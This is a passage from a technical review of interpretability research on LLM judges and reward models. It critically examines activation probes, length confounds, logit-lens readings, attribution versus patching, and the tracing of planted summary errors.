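| 6 | B | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

A probe that picks A whenever x is positive gets all six pairs right, but so does a rule that picks the shorter answer. The best straight-line prediction of x from length is −L. If we subtract this prediction from x and apply the probe to the remainder, it is right on pairs 2 to 5 and wrong on pairs 1 and 6. In pair 1, for example, A is so much shorter that the line predicts an x of 2, but x is only 1, so the remainder is negative and the probe picks B. The activation therefore contains some information about the better answer beyond length, but less than the probe's perfect score suggested. If the activation had always equalled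 −L, the probe would still have scored six out of six on x, but the remainder would have been zero on every pair and the probe could only have guessed.

On LLMBar, regressing out the nine features lowered the residual-stream probe's score from 0.846 to 0.686 and the lens probe's from 0.758 to 0.610. With shuffled labels, the two probes scored 0.507 and 0.500. The corrected probe beat its shuffled control for all 50 judges, but the correction removed about half of the residual-stream probe's lead over that control.

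The corrected figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low if good answers on LLMBar do tend to be shorter, because removing length also removes part of any quality signal that varies with it. It could be too high because linear regression can leave nonlinear traces of length behind. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found that the correction can also add information about the unwanted feature to the data, which nonlinear classifiers such as decision trees then use. They found that accuracy fell as it should with logistic regression, the kind of classifier Mukherjee and Sitaram used.

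Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a subset of LLMBar balanced for length, where the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict 0.482. Hamdan and colleagues warn that balancing can inflate accuracy by dropping the examples that are hardest to classify. The judges' accuracy rose only slightly on the subset, from 0.456 to 0.482, so the subset was not much easier for them, though it may have been for the probe. Still, balancing and regression have different flaws and gave almost the same accuracy, so length is unlikely to explain everything the probe learned.

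The residual-stream probe outperforms the lens probe on seven of the eight benchmarks, which Mukherjee and Sitaram count as another control. This is less convincing because richer inputs can give a probe more surface cues as well as more information about quality.

The 50 judges are not 50 independent tests, since six of them, for instance, are sizes of Qwen2.5. When Mukherjee and Sitaram resampled whole model families instead of single judges, the lens probe's average gain over the original verdict fell only from 0.117 to 0.108, with a 95% interval from 0.089 to 0.127. The gain was positive in all 21 families, and HH-RLHF was the only benchmark whose interval included zero. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few families, but this test can't rule out that the probe reads a cue in the answer pairs, because every family judged the same pairs.

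### When length predicts the labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram call the length-only classifier's accuracy the surface-confound score and use it as a diagnostic. Anyone with a small labelled sample can compute it before training a probe. Across the eight benchmarks, its rank correlation with the lens probe's gain over the original verdict was 0.90 (p = 0.005, from a comparison with all 40,320 possible orderings of the benchmarks). Dropping any one benchmark left the correlation between 0.86 and 0.96, and scores from the first run had a correlation of 0.95 with the gains in the second. The judges' average accuracy correlated only weakly with the gain (0.21), so the score does more than identify benchmarks on which judges are weak.

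In a regression over the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, a score higher by 0.1 was associated with an extra gain of about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a probe when the score is above about 0.75 and otherwise using the order-averaged verdict. They ask users to recheck the threshold on new data because it is based on only eight benchmarks.

*RewardBench* describes choosing preferred answers that are similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, so that a reward model could not succeed by favouring long answers. This makes the test harder for a model with that bias, but if the preferred answers are often shorter, a classifier trained on the labels can score highly by learning to pick the shorter one.

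Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the length-only classifier with their lens probe, and the classifier scored higher on two benchmarks. On LLMBar it scored 0.80, above the lens probe's 0.758 but below the residual-stream probe's 0.846. On RewardBench 2 it scored 0.96, above both probes. They argue that the classifier would make a poor judge because it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and scores only 0.52 on JudgeBench. But their probes also need labels, and score only 0.540 and 0.548 on JudgeBench.

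The probes retain some accuracy after the correction for surface features, which is better evidence that they read quality. On RewardBench 2, however, their remaining lead over shuffled labels is only 0.086. Surface features predict 98% of the labels there, so it is almost impossible to separate them from quality with that data.

The correlation of 0.90 is useful for predicting when a trained probe will beat the verdict. But it is weak evidence about what the probe reads, because a probe that had learned only length would also gain most where length predicts the labels best.

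### Scoring one answer at a time

Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation also predicts that probes should not help with pointwise judging, because it involves no comparison that differences in position or length could bias. They tested this on 80 rated answers from each of two sets of human ratings in Indian languages. Samiksha covers health questions, and Pariksha covers health, finance and everyday life.

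On Samiksha, the average rank correlation with human ratings across 50 judges was −0.006 for the emitted score, −0.005 for the best single layer and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, the corresponding averages across 44 judges were 0.013, 0.003 and −0.053. As predicted, reading the activations gave no advantage over using the emitted score.

But this was a weak test, because the judges' own scores were also unrelated to the human ratings. With 80 answers, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.11 in either direction for a single judge, and a probe has little data to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier found judge-human correlations averaging 0.09 on Samiksha. On Pariksha, however, five large judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, reached average correlations between 0.21 and 0.42 on three criteria, and pairs of human raters reached 0.36 to 0.47. Pariksha's ratings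 therefore contain a signal that capable judges can detect. The judges in the probing study may have been unable to do the task, in which case their activations would have contained little information about quality for a probe to find.

The null result also seems to conflict with Lai and colleagues' gains in pointwise scoring with LAGER, which combines rating logits from every layer. Mukherjee and Sitaram list four differences between the studies: pairwise or pointwise judging, adversarial or ordinary answers, a trained probe or untrained averaging, and the quantity being read. The first difference can't explain this conflict, because the Samiksha and Pariksha tests were also pointwise.

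Their broader answer is that reading activations helps whenever the error arises at the output stage, from sources such as surface cues or poorly calibrated rating probabilities. Girrbach and colleagues found that probes helped most when these probabilities were poorly calibrated. This explanation fits all the results, but it weakens the prediction that probes won't help in pointwise judging. It also means that a low surface-confound score is no reason to rule out a probe, because the score doesn't measure calibration.

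More recent work also counts against generalising from the null result. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) predicts corrections from a frozen judge's activations and rating logits, then applies them at one layer. Its scores correlated best with aggregated human ratings among the compared methods that leave the judge's weights unchanged.

### What the labels contribute

The most serious objection to comparing the judge's 0.456 with the probe's 0.846 is that the probe was trained on LLMBar's labels, which the judge never saw. Even a probe restricted to the judge's output would benefit from training on a benchmark where that output is systematically wrong. In a related experiment on LLMBar, a reader limited to the final layer reached 0.582, compared with 0.454 for the order-averaged verdict. Adding the other layers raised accuracy to 0.738. Nearly half of the total improvement over the verdict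 therefore came without reading the earlier layers.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested whether a probe transfers to a new judge by training it on lens features from 49 judges and applying it to the remaining one. On LLMBar, the probe beat the held-out judge's own verdict by 0.08 on average, and it did better for 78% of judges. It did worse than the verdict on JudgeBench (−0.01) and RewardBench 2 (−0.03). Adding answer length to the probe's inputs raised the gain on LLMBar to 0.32, but they don't count this as evidence about activations because length predicts LLMBar's labels so well.

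A gain of 0.08 brings average accuracy on LLMBar to between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on which version of the verdict is the baseline. Even this test does not fully answer the objection. The probe had no labelled activations from the new judge, but each answer pair has the same label for every judge, so the probe had still learned which kinds of answer are labelled better in LLMBar. The low accuracy may also understate what the activations contain, since different judges could encode the same information at different depths.

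Transfer between benchmarks was worse. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 lost 0.29. When Mukherjee and Sitaram left out each benchmark in turn, the transferred probe beat the verdict on only one of the eight. Pooling training data from several datasets gave a small gain of 0.03 on the held-out dataset. A probe that read general quality should transfer better, although differences in the scale of the activations could also disrupt transfer.

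Some evidence suggests that judges' activations contain information about quality. Maiya and colleagues trained probes without preference labels that beat prompting, though Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that those experiments controlled only for position. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's data, probe accuracy rose with the judge's accuracy. This would be surprising if the probes detected only length, since weak models can presumably represent length too. But that comparison pools all eight benchmarks, and some may be easier for both judges and probes.

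Regression and balancing also leave in place any cue that Mukherjee and Sitaram did not measure. In 134 of the 319 adversarial LLMBar pairs, the better answer comes from a weaker source, so a probe could do well by choosing answers that read like a weak model's. Tone is another possible cue, because Zeng and colleagues deliberately sought worse answers with a more polished or engaging tone. None of the nine surface features directly measures authorship or tone. The 0.686 that remains after the correction is therefore evidence of information beyond those features, but an unknown part of that information may be about style.

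Training a classifier on the text alone would help show whether the probe reads quality or surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this comparison when testing whether activations encode which capabilities a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings. For LLMBar, the equivalent would be to train a classifier on embeddings of the instruction and both answers, using the same labels as the probe. If its accuracy came close to the probe's 0.846, the text and labels would be enough to explain the probe's accuracy, regardless of what the judge had computed about the answers.

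## Reading the score layer by layer, and why attribution misleads

Training a probe requires labels, and the probe may learn a shortcut from them. The logit lens and attribution avoid this problem because they read activations with the model's own output-layer weights. In a reward model, both methods take only a few lines of arithmetic. They show where the score becomes visible and which components contribute to it directly, but experiments that alter those components suggest that they do not necessarily determine the score.

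### From the logit lens to the reward lens

The logit lens goes back to a 2020 post by a researcher writing as nostalgebraist. In GPT-2, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), its predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer. A reward model has no vocabulary to predict, so Nadaf's library uses the weight vector w instead. If h_l is the residual stream at the final token after layer l, the "reward lens" reading is

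lens_l = w · h_l + b

This is the reward the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

The same vector splits the reward into contributions. Let h₀ be the token's starting vector, and let a_l and m_l be the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at layer l. Since the final vector h_L is the sum of all these terms, the reward is

r = w · h₀ + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + … + (w · a_L + w · m_L) + b

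Skywork-Reward has 32 layers, so its reward splits into 65 contributions and a constant.

The earlier example shows how this works. It has w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = 0.2, and its two answers have rewards of 1.7 and 0.7. Suppose the network has two layers, and each layer's contribution is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. The better answer starts at (1, 0, 0), layer 1 adds (1, 1, 0) and layer 2 adds (1, 0, 0.5). The worse answer also starts at (1, 0, 0), but layer 1 adds (0.5, 1, 0) and layer 2 adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

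| | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | b | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Worse answer | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.0 |

The lens readings are running totals of each row, with b included from the start. The gap between the two answers is 0 at the start, 0.25 after layer 1 and 1.0 after layer 2.

Real models complicate this because they normalise the final vector before multiplying it by w. A common method divides h_L by the root mean square of its entries, σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Since σ depends on the whole vector, the contributions no longer add up independently. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023), a study of a text generator, restored an exact sum by fixing σ at its value in the original run. Nadaf leaves the normalisation out of both the lens and the attribution,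 so the terms add up to w · h_L + b, which is not the model's output. He calls the inconsistency small and reports that it doesn't affect the depths reported below. The split is even more approximate for ArmoRM, because the averaged vector used in place of w ignores the model's prompt-dependent weights.

### The depth at which a preference becomes readable

Nadaf ran the lens on about 695 answer pairs from RewardBench for each model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each pair, he recorded how far through the network, as a fraction of its depth, the gap between the two readings first reached half its final value, with the same sign. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across pairs, along with ArmoRM's average final gap.

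| Pairs | Skywork-Reward, depth | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

Nadaf interprets the late, uniform depth in Skywork-Reward as consistent with a single preference mechanism assembled near the output, and the scattered depths in ArmoRM as a sign of its separate objectives. ArmoRM's results may have a simpler explanation, since its depth is always shallower when the final gap is smaller. When two answers end up with nearly equal scores, a small fluctuation in a middle layer can exceed half the final gap, and that first crossing sets the depth even if the gap then closes again.

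The Skywork result is steadier, but it shows when the preference becomes readable along w, which may be later than when it forms. Training fitted w only to the final vector, so a middle layer could separate good answers from bad ones along another direction, which later layers then convert into a difference along w. The tuned lens was designed for a similar problem in text generators, and trains a small correction for each layer. The paper that introduced it found that the uncorrected logit lens was biased towards certain words until the very end of GPT-Neo and was unreliable on several other models.

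Mukherjee and Sitaram found signs that reward models already contain information about human preferences in their middle layers. The best middle layer had a rank correlation of 0.355 with human labels, against 0.055 for the reward itself. The comparison favours the middle layers because it uses only the best one, and 0.055 is surprisingly low for models trained on preferences. Still, the result is consistent with the lens detecting a preference long after the network could have used it.

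Attribution also assigns large contributions to the end of the network. When Nadaf ranked components by the size of their contribution to each pair, the last MLP layer was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in helpfulness, safety and correctness, in both models. In Skywork-Reward, the MLP layers just before it appeared almost as often. The top components varied more in ArmoRM, where the MLP at layer 12 (counting from 0) was the second most frequent on safety pairs.

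He also measured the overlap between the top-ten lists for different categories, dividing the number of components two lists shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork-Reward and 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward might use one mechanism for every category, or its last MLP layers might write large vectors whatever the question. In either case, a component that ranks highly for nearly every pair does little to explain why one answer scored higher than the other.

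### A large contribution and a large effect

An invented reward model shows how a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Three components process the ice answer with its unfavourable note. They share two entries of the residual stream: x, which has a weight of 1 in w, and n, which has a weight of 0. Both entries start at 0.

The first component detects the note, sets n to 1 and lowers x by 0.1. The second lowers x by 2n. The third is a backup that lowers x by 1.8n + x if that quantity is positive, and otherwise does nothing.

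With all three components in place, x falls to −0.1 and then to −2.1. The backup computes 1.8 − 2.1, which is negative, so it leaves x unchanged. The note therefore lowers the answer's score by 2.1 points. If an experimenter removes the second component, x is still −0.1 when the backup runs, so the backup computes 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 and lowers x by that amount, to −1.8.

| Component | Direct contribution | Cost of the note after removal | Points restored by removal |
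|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Second | −2.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

Attribution ranks the second component far above the others because it directly contributed almost the whole penalty, but removing it restores only 0.3 points. Removing the first component restores all the lost points, although it directly contributed only 0.1, because both later components depend on its signal. Removing the third alone changes nothing, but removing it together with the second restores 2.0 points. Removing one component at a time would therefore not reveal that the third matters.

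McGrath and colleagues use terms from causal inference for these quantities. A component's direct effect goes straight from its output to the final score, and its indirect effect goes through later components. An experimenter who changes the component observes the total effect, which is the sum of the two. The first component has a direct effect of 0.1 and an indirect effect of 2.0, for a total of 2.1. The second has a direct effect of 2.0, but the backup cancels 1.7 of it, leaving a total of 0.3.

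They found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind text generator, as it completed factual statements. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected the damage to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since the change would also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers the damage was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except near the end of the network. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the predicted word's score also lowered it less.

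*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses subtraction to estimate how much later components compensate for a removed head. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. If the output fell by more than 0.5, later components would have performed worse without the head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can therefore understate a component's importance and misrepresent what it did. It also argues that attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, which would explain why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

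### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf tested whether attribution predicts causal effects in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. He took one answer pair from each of three categories and ran the preferred answer through the model 64 times. Each time, he replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on the rejected answer and measured the change in reward. He then ranked the 64 components by attribution and by patching effect, and correlated the two rankings.

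| Pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These values would be close to 1 if attribution were a good guide to causal importance. None exceeds 0.13, and the three that differ significantly from zero are all negative. But each value comes from a single pair, so the means are weak evidence of how the models treat other answers. Time is one obstacle to a larger test, since patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, while attribution took about 10 seconds.

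The mismatch is clearest on the Skywork helpfulness pair, where the last three MLP layers had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points) but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.31 points, the second by 11.53 and the first attention layer by 6.09. On the correctness pair, patching attention layers 9, 11 and 14 had the largest effects, at 13 to 16 points each.

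Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate for a missing late MLP layer, as the backup does in the invented example. This cannot be right for the last MLP layer, because no later component can compensate for it. Replacing its output at the final token must change w · h_L by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. If 5.60 is that difference, the patch should have moved the result by 5.60 points.

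One possible explanation is that the 5.60 describes the contribution to one answer, and the contribution to the other was similar. Another is that the library misaligns answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops at the end of the shorter one. If the rejected answer is shorter, the copying stops before the preferred answer's final token. The model computes the reward only at that token, so patching the last MLP layer would have no effect, however much the layer contributed. If the rejected answer is longer, the final token receives an activation from partway through the rejected answer. The near-zero effects in late layers may therefore come partly from this misalignment.

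Interventions at the last layer have the opposite problem, because they can only repeat what attribution has already shown. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and added them to the activations at increasing strengths, by default after the last layer. In Skywork-Reward, the reward rose along straight lines, which he takes as strong evidence that the model represents these concepts linearly. But adding αv there changes w · h_L by α(w · v), which is linear in α for any direction v. The slope should be the length of w times the cosine between v and w. In his results, the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts, as expected if the experiment simply measured w · v.

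### What large effects in the first layers mean

Suppose an experimenter replaces the starting vectors at every position with those of the rejected answer. The model then outputs the rejected answer's usual reward, so the reward changes by the full difference between the two answers' rewards. This would happen in any model, however it grades answers.

Patching the first MLP layer at every position comes close to this. Only one attention layer has run by then, so the MLP's output still depends heavily on the word at each position. A large effect shows that the reward depends on what the text says, but it doesn't show where or how the model evaluates the text.

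Even so, the effect of 30.31 is too large to come from a change of text alone. Across Nadaf's helpfulness pairs, the average gap between the answers was 6.4 points. This pair's gap may have been larger, but an effect nearly five times the average suggests that the patch disrupted the model. The patched run combined the starting vectors of one answer's words with first-layer MLP outputs for the other's, a mixture that no real text would produce.

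A patch is easier to interpret if the two texts differ in only one small place. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends creating the altered prompt by replacing key tokens with others. It reports tentative evidence that some other ways of corrupting a prompt cause abnormal behaviour, and it finds that results can depend on the method and the metric. Much of the advice in Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) is also about the choice of metric and what a patch can show about a circuit.

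For the ice answer, an experimenter could run the model once with the note and once with a neutral line of equal length, then patch activations between the runs only at the note's positions. In the first layers, this would amount to swapping the note itself. The experimenter would look for the layer where patching those positions stops affecting the score and patching the last position starts to, since that is where attention moves the note's influence to the last position.

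### Forty-one judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared attribution with causal effects on a much larger scale. They removed components from 41 judges while they ran, and correlated the effects with each component's direct contribution. The average correlation was 0.31 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.33), and the correlation was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer 30, but the effects of removal peaked at layer 18. In this sample, attribution is a weak guide to causal importance. The negative correlations in Nadaf's study seem to come from his small number of pairs or his patching method.

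The correlation for reward models was also weak, at 0.32. An earlier estimate of about 0.97 would have made attribution look almost perfectly reliable, but a check with randomly chosen heads showed that this estimate was an artefact.

Their explanation is that attribution misses indirect effects. When they separated direct from indirect effects, 82% of the effect of surface biases, such as position and length, on the verdict was indirect. More of it passed through MLP layers (0.63) than through attention (0.39), though these figures were calculated separately and need not add up to one. An estimate based on stored activations, which takes less compute, also agreed better with direct effects (0.78) than with total effects (0.66). The indirect share could differ for whatever the judges compute about quality.

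They also measured how early a patch could change a judge's verdict. For each answer pair, they ran the judge on both orders of the answers. Then they copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other, at one of ten depths, and let that run finish. The judge's "causal decision depth" is the shallowest depth at which the patch changed the emitted verdict for more than half of the 8 to 12 pairs they used for that judge.

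This patch avoids the problem with Nadaf's early layers. The last words of the prompt are the same in both runs, so in the first layers the last position contains almost no information about which answer came first. A patch can flip the verdict only after attention has moved enough information about the answers into that position.

The median decision depth was 0.58 of the way through the network, but the verdict was not readable with the logit lens until 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching changed the verdict at an earlier depth than the one where the lens first showed it. The 0.58 is approximate because the depth grid is coarse and the samples are small, but the difference spans about three grid steps. Decision depth was much later, between 0.9 and 1.0, when judges scored a single answer against a rubric, so the early figure should be expected only for pairwise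 comparisons.

Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that middle layers hold the information in a form that later layers can use but a linear readout cannot yet recover. On easy pairs, a tuned lens found the verdict no earlier than the logit lens did, although it should help if the information merely lies along a different direction there. The untrained logit lens was wrong at every depth on adversarial pairs.

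A successful patch at depth 0.58 doesn't show that the judge has assessed quality by then. The patch copies the entire vector, which might contain a judgment about which answer is better or just the position of the longer one. The method also requires a judge whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped. A judge that always picks the first answer outputs the same letter in both runs, leaving no different verdict to copy. The depth figures exclude two of the 41 judges because they never met the majority criterion.

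Layers after the median decision depth still contribute to the verdict. When Mukherjee and Sitaram steered the judges, the effect per unit of steering strength was 0.13 at 20% of depth, 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. They describe the decision depth as the first point where their patches carry enough information to flip the verdict, and allow that the decision may form gradually over several layers.

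### Patches that create unnatural activations

Causal evidence also has a weakness, because interventions often create activations the model never produces by itself, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations have two entries and all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They also measured such shifts in language models under three common intervention methods, including one that adds the average difference between two groups of activations.

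An unnatural activation is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the part that changed, but it can mislead when it triggers computations that ordinary inputs never trigger. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that takes four numbers and assigns them to class A if any of the network's three units is active. The third unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs zero for all four.

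The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network switches to class A, as an experimenter would predict, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising real A inputs. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered vector back to the nearest point between the natural A inputs, the unit stopped responding and the network no longer switched to class A.

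Some studies of evaluator models are more exposed to this problem than others. Mukherjee and Sitaram's depth measurement copies a whole residual vector from a real run, so the vector is natural, although it may not fit with the unpatched positions before it. Nadaf replaces one component's output and leaves the others alone, which creates a mixed vector. Setting a component to zero can move the model even further from anything it normally computes.

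Nadaf's library includes a check based on Grant and colleagues' work. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of clean ones, relative to the normal variation in each direction, and flags the patch if that distance is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the reward by less than 10% of the original gap between the answers, and pernicious otherwise.

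Neither threshold separates real effects from spurious ones well. By this measure, a typical clean vector with 4,096 independently varying entries lies about √4096 = 64 from the average, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly everything. Patching a component that the model relies on should also change the reward by more than 10% of the gap. The reported correlations come from the library's ordinary patching method, which doesn't include this check. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in varied contexts, because a patch that looks harmless on one set of prompts can change the output on another.

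## Tracing how a judge registers a planted error

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied whether a judge rating news summaries identifies a defect or just gives a rating that fits patterns in its training data. They planted a single error in one copy of a summary, so that the two versions differed in only one small place. They recorded which tokens had changed and copied activations between the runs with and without the error.

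### Eight kinds of error

Vasava and Jiang studied two open models fine-tuned for grading: Themis, a version of Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus, a version of Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 32 attention heads per layer.

The articles and summaries come from the CNN/DailyMail news dataset. GPT-4o inserted one error into each summary. Four kinds of error damage readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, and clauses or sentences in the wrong order. The other four damage adequacy, the summary's agreement with the article: a swapped name, a swapped number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, and an antonym or negation that reverses a statement. GPT-4o also returned lists of the old and new tokens, which the experimenters used to find where to patch. When they checked about 20 pairs of each kind by hand, 19 or 20 usually passed.

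They drew 200 pairs of each kind under each of three random seeds, or 4,800 pairs in total. The judge rated every summary from 1 to 5 and gave only the digit. Prometheus needed five worked examples in its prompt to do this reliably. Girrbach and colleagues also had trouble getting a bare rating from it.

### The normalized patching effect

Restoring half a point means more when an error has cost one point than when it has cost three. Vasava and Jiang therefore divide the change a patch causes by the change the error caused:

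effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

X is a number calculated from the judge's output. The clean run has no error, the corrupt run has one, and the patched run is the corrupt run with an activation copied in from the clean run. An effect of 1 means the patch undoes the error's whole influence on X, and 0 means it doesn't change X. A negative effect means the patch moves X further from its clean value.

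In an invented example, an article reports that Mayor Lopez opened a bridge, and the planted error changes "Lopez" to "Chen" in the summary. The expected rating falls from 4.2 to 2.7. If copying one layer's output from the clean run raises the rating to 3.0, the patch recovers 0.3 of the 1.5 points lost, an effect of 0.2. If the error had lowered the rating by only 0.05, a patch that raised it by 0.01 would also have an effect of 0.2. Vasava and Jiang discarded pairs whose expected rating changed by less than 0.05, because dividing by such small changes makes the measure unstable.

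They used the expected rating as X for patches near the error. For patches at the last position, X is the logit of the clean run's rating minus the logit of the corrupt run's rating. Suppose the judge gives the clean summary a 4 and the corrupt one a 2, so X is the logit of "4" minus the logit of "2". If X is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupt run, a patch that raises X from −2 to −1.25 has an effect of 0.75 / 5 = 0.15.

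### From the changed name to the rating

To find where the judge processes the error, Vasava and Jiang patched a window of six tokens starting at the changed token. The MLP outputs that mattered were at the changed token, in layers 0 to 5. This pattern held for every kind of error in both judges and was strongest for names, numbers and antonyms.

An early patch at "Chen" is nearly the same as changing the word back, as in Nadaf's study, so this result shows only that the rating depends on the name. It doesn't establish their interpretation that early layers register the error.

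Recognising the error requires information from the article, which only attention can bring to the summary. For swapped names and numbers, patching attention outputs at the changed token had clear effects in the middle layers. Vasava and Jiang interpret this as attention retrieving the matching fact from the article, though patching doesn't show which words the heads drew on. For a wrong preposition, the effects spread over the next two or three tokens in layers 0 to 10, which would be consistent with the judge checking the surrounding grammar.

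Wrong tenses, reordering, pronouns and antonyms produced only weak attention effects in the window. Vasava and Jiang suggest that the last position draws directly on distant tokens in these cases, but they did not patch those tokens. They also conclude that judges process readability errors through the neighbouring words and adequacy errors at the changed word. The evidence for this contrast comes mainly from prepositions, names and numbers, three of the eight kinds of error.

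Information about the error reaches the last position of the prompt through attention in layers 13 to 15 of Themis. The effects of the MLP layers above then grow, with peaks around layers 17 to 18 and 25 to 27 and the largest effect at layer 31. At this position, the average effect of an MLP layer was 0.010 below layer 15 and 0.151 from layer 15 upwards. Patching one layer also changes what later layers compute, so these effects are not shares of the lost rating and can sum to more than 1. For the seventeen layers from 15 upwards, they sum to about 2.6.

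Vasava and Jiang describe a two-stage process in which attention compares and routes information, then the upper MLP layers write the rating. Prometheus works in roughly the same way, but attention at its last position matters at more depths, up to layer 30. Copying the final MLP layer's clean output into the corrupt run moves Prometheus's result away from the clean rating, whereas it moves Themis's result strongly towards it. Vasava and Jiang call the Prometheus effect a correction, but patching the last layer measures little more than that layer's direct contribution, so it can't show what purpose the contribution serves.

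With the logit lens, the rating tokens have almost no probability through about layer 22. Their probability then rises most steeply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus for all eight kinds of error. Vasava and Jiang say that the decision "crystallizes" there. But the total probability of the digits 1 to 5 can rise simply because the model is preparing to output a digit, and in that case we would expect the depth to be the same for every kind of error. The choice between a 2 and a 4 might be settled much earlier. Patches at layers 13 to 15 already change the result, and Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that patches could change pairwise verdicts at layers well before the lens showed them. Comparing the five ratings' logits only with one another at each layer would help distinguish choosing a rating from preparing to output a digit.

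The final ratings vary with the type of error. Themis tends to give a 2 for swapped names and reversed statements, a 4 for a wrong tense, and a 3 for the rest. Prometheus gives a 1 for swapped names and reversed statements and a 4 for most other errors, with less confidence.

Vasava and Jiang repeated the patching and logit-lens experiments on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The rating tokens became readable at the same layers, and the main attention layer in Prometheus moved up to layer 16. The route therefore doesn't depend on CNN/DailyMail's style of summary, although the experiments used the same judges and types of error.

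### Removing one head at a time

To find which heads affect the verdict, Vasava and Jiang set each of the 1,024 heads to zero in turn while the judge rated summaries with errors. If removing a head moved the output back towards the clean rating, that head had helped lower the rating, and if removing it moved the output further away, the head had helped keep the rating up.

In Themis, 30.2% of the heads with an effect above Vasava and Jiang's threshold were in layers 10 and 11, which contain 6.25% of all heads. Both kinds of head appeared there for every type of error. In Prometheus, 39.9% were in layers 10 to 15, about twice the 18.75% expected from an even spread. Vasava and Jiang conclude that a narrow band of heads implements the verdict. The clustering in Themis is strong, but about 70% of the heads above the threshold are outside layers 10 and 11.

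The test removed heads only from runs with an error, so it can't distinguish a head that responds to the wrong name from one that lowers the rating of every summary. That would take a comparison with clean summaries. The test can also miss heads that do the same job, because when one is removed the others still do it. This may be why removing single heads in layers 13 to 15 of Themis had little effect, even though patching a whole attention layer there had more.

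### What fine-tuning changed

Vasava and Jiang also ran the patching and logit-lens experiments on Llama-3-8B, the model Themis was developed from. The table compares the two models on their average MLP effects at the last position and on the layer where the rating tokens become readable.

| Model and dataset | Below layer 15 | Layer 15 and above | Readable at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CNN/DailyMail | 0.056 | 0.131 | 28 |
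| Themis, CNN/DailyMail | 0.010 | 0.151 | 26 |
| Themis, XSum | 0.007 | 0.153 | 26 |
| Prometheus, XSum | −0.003 | 0.088 | 25 |

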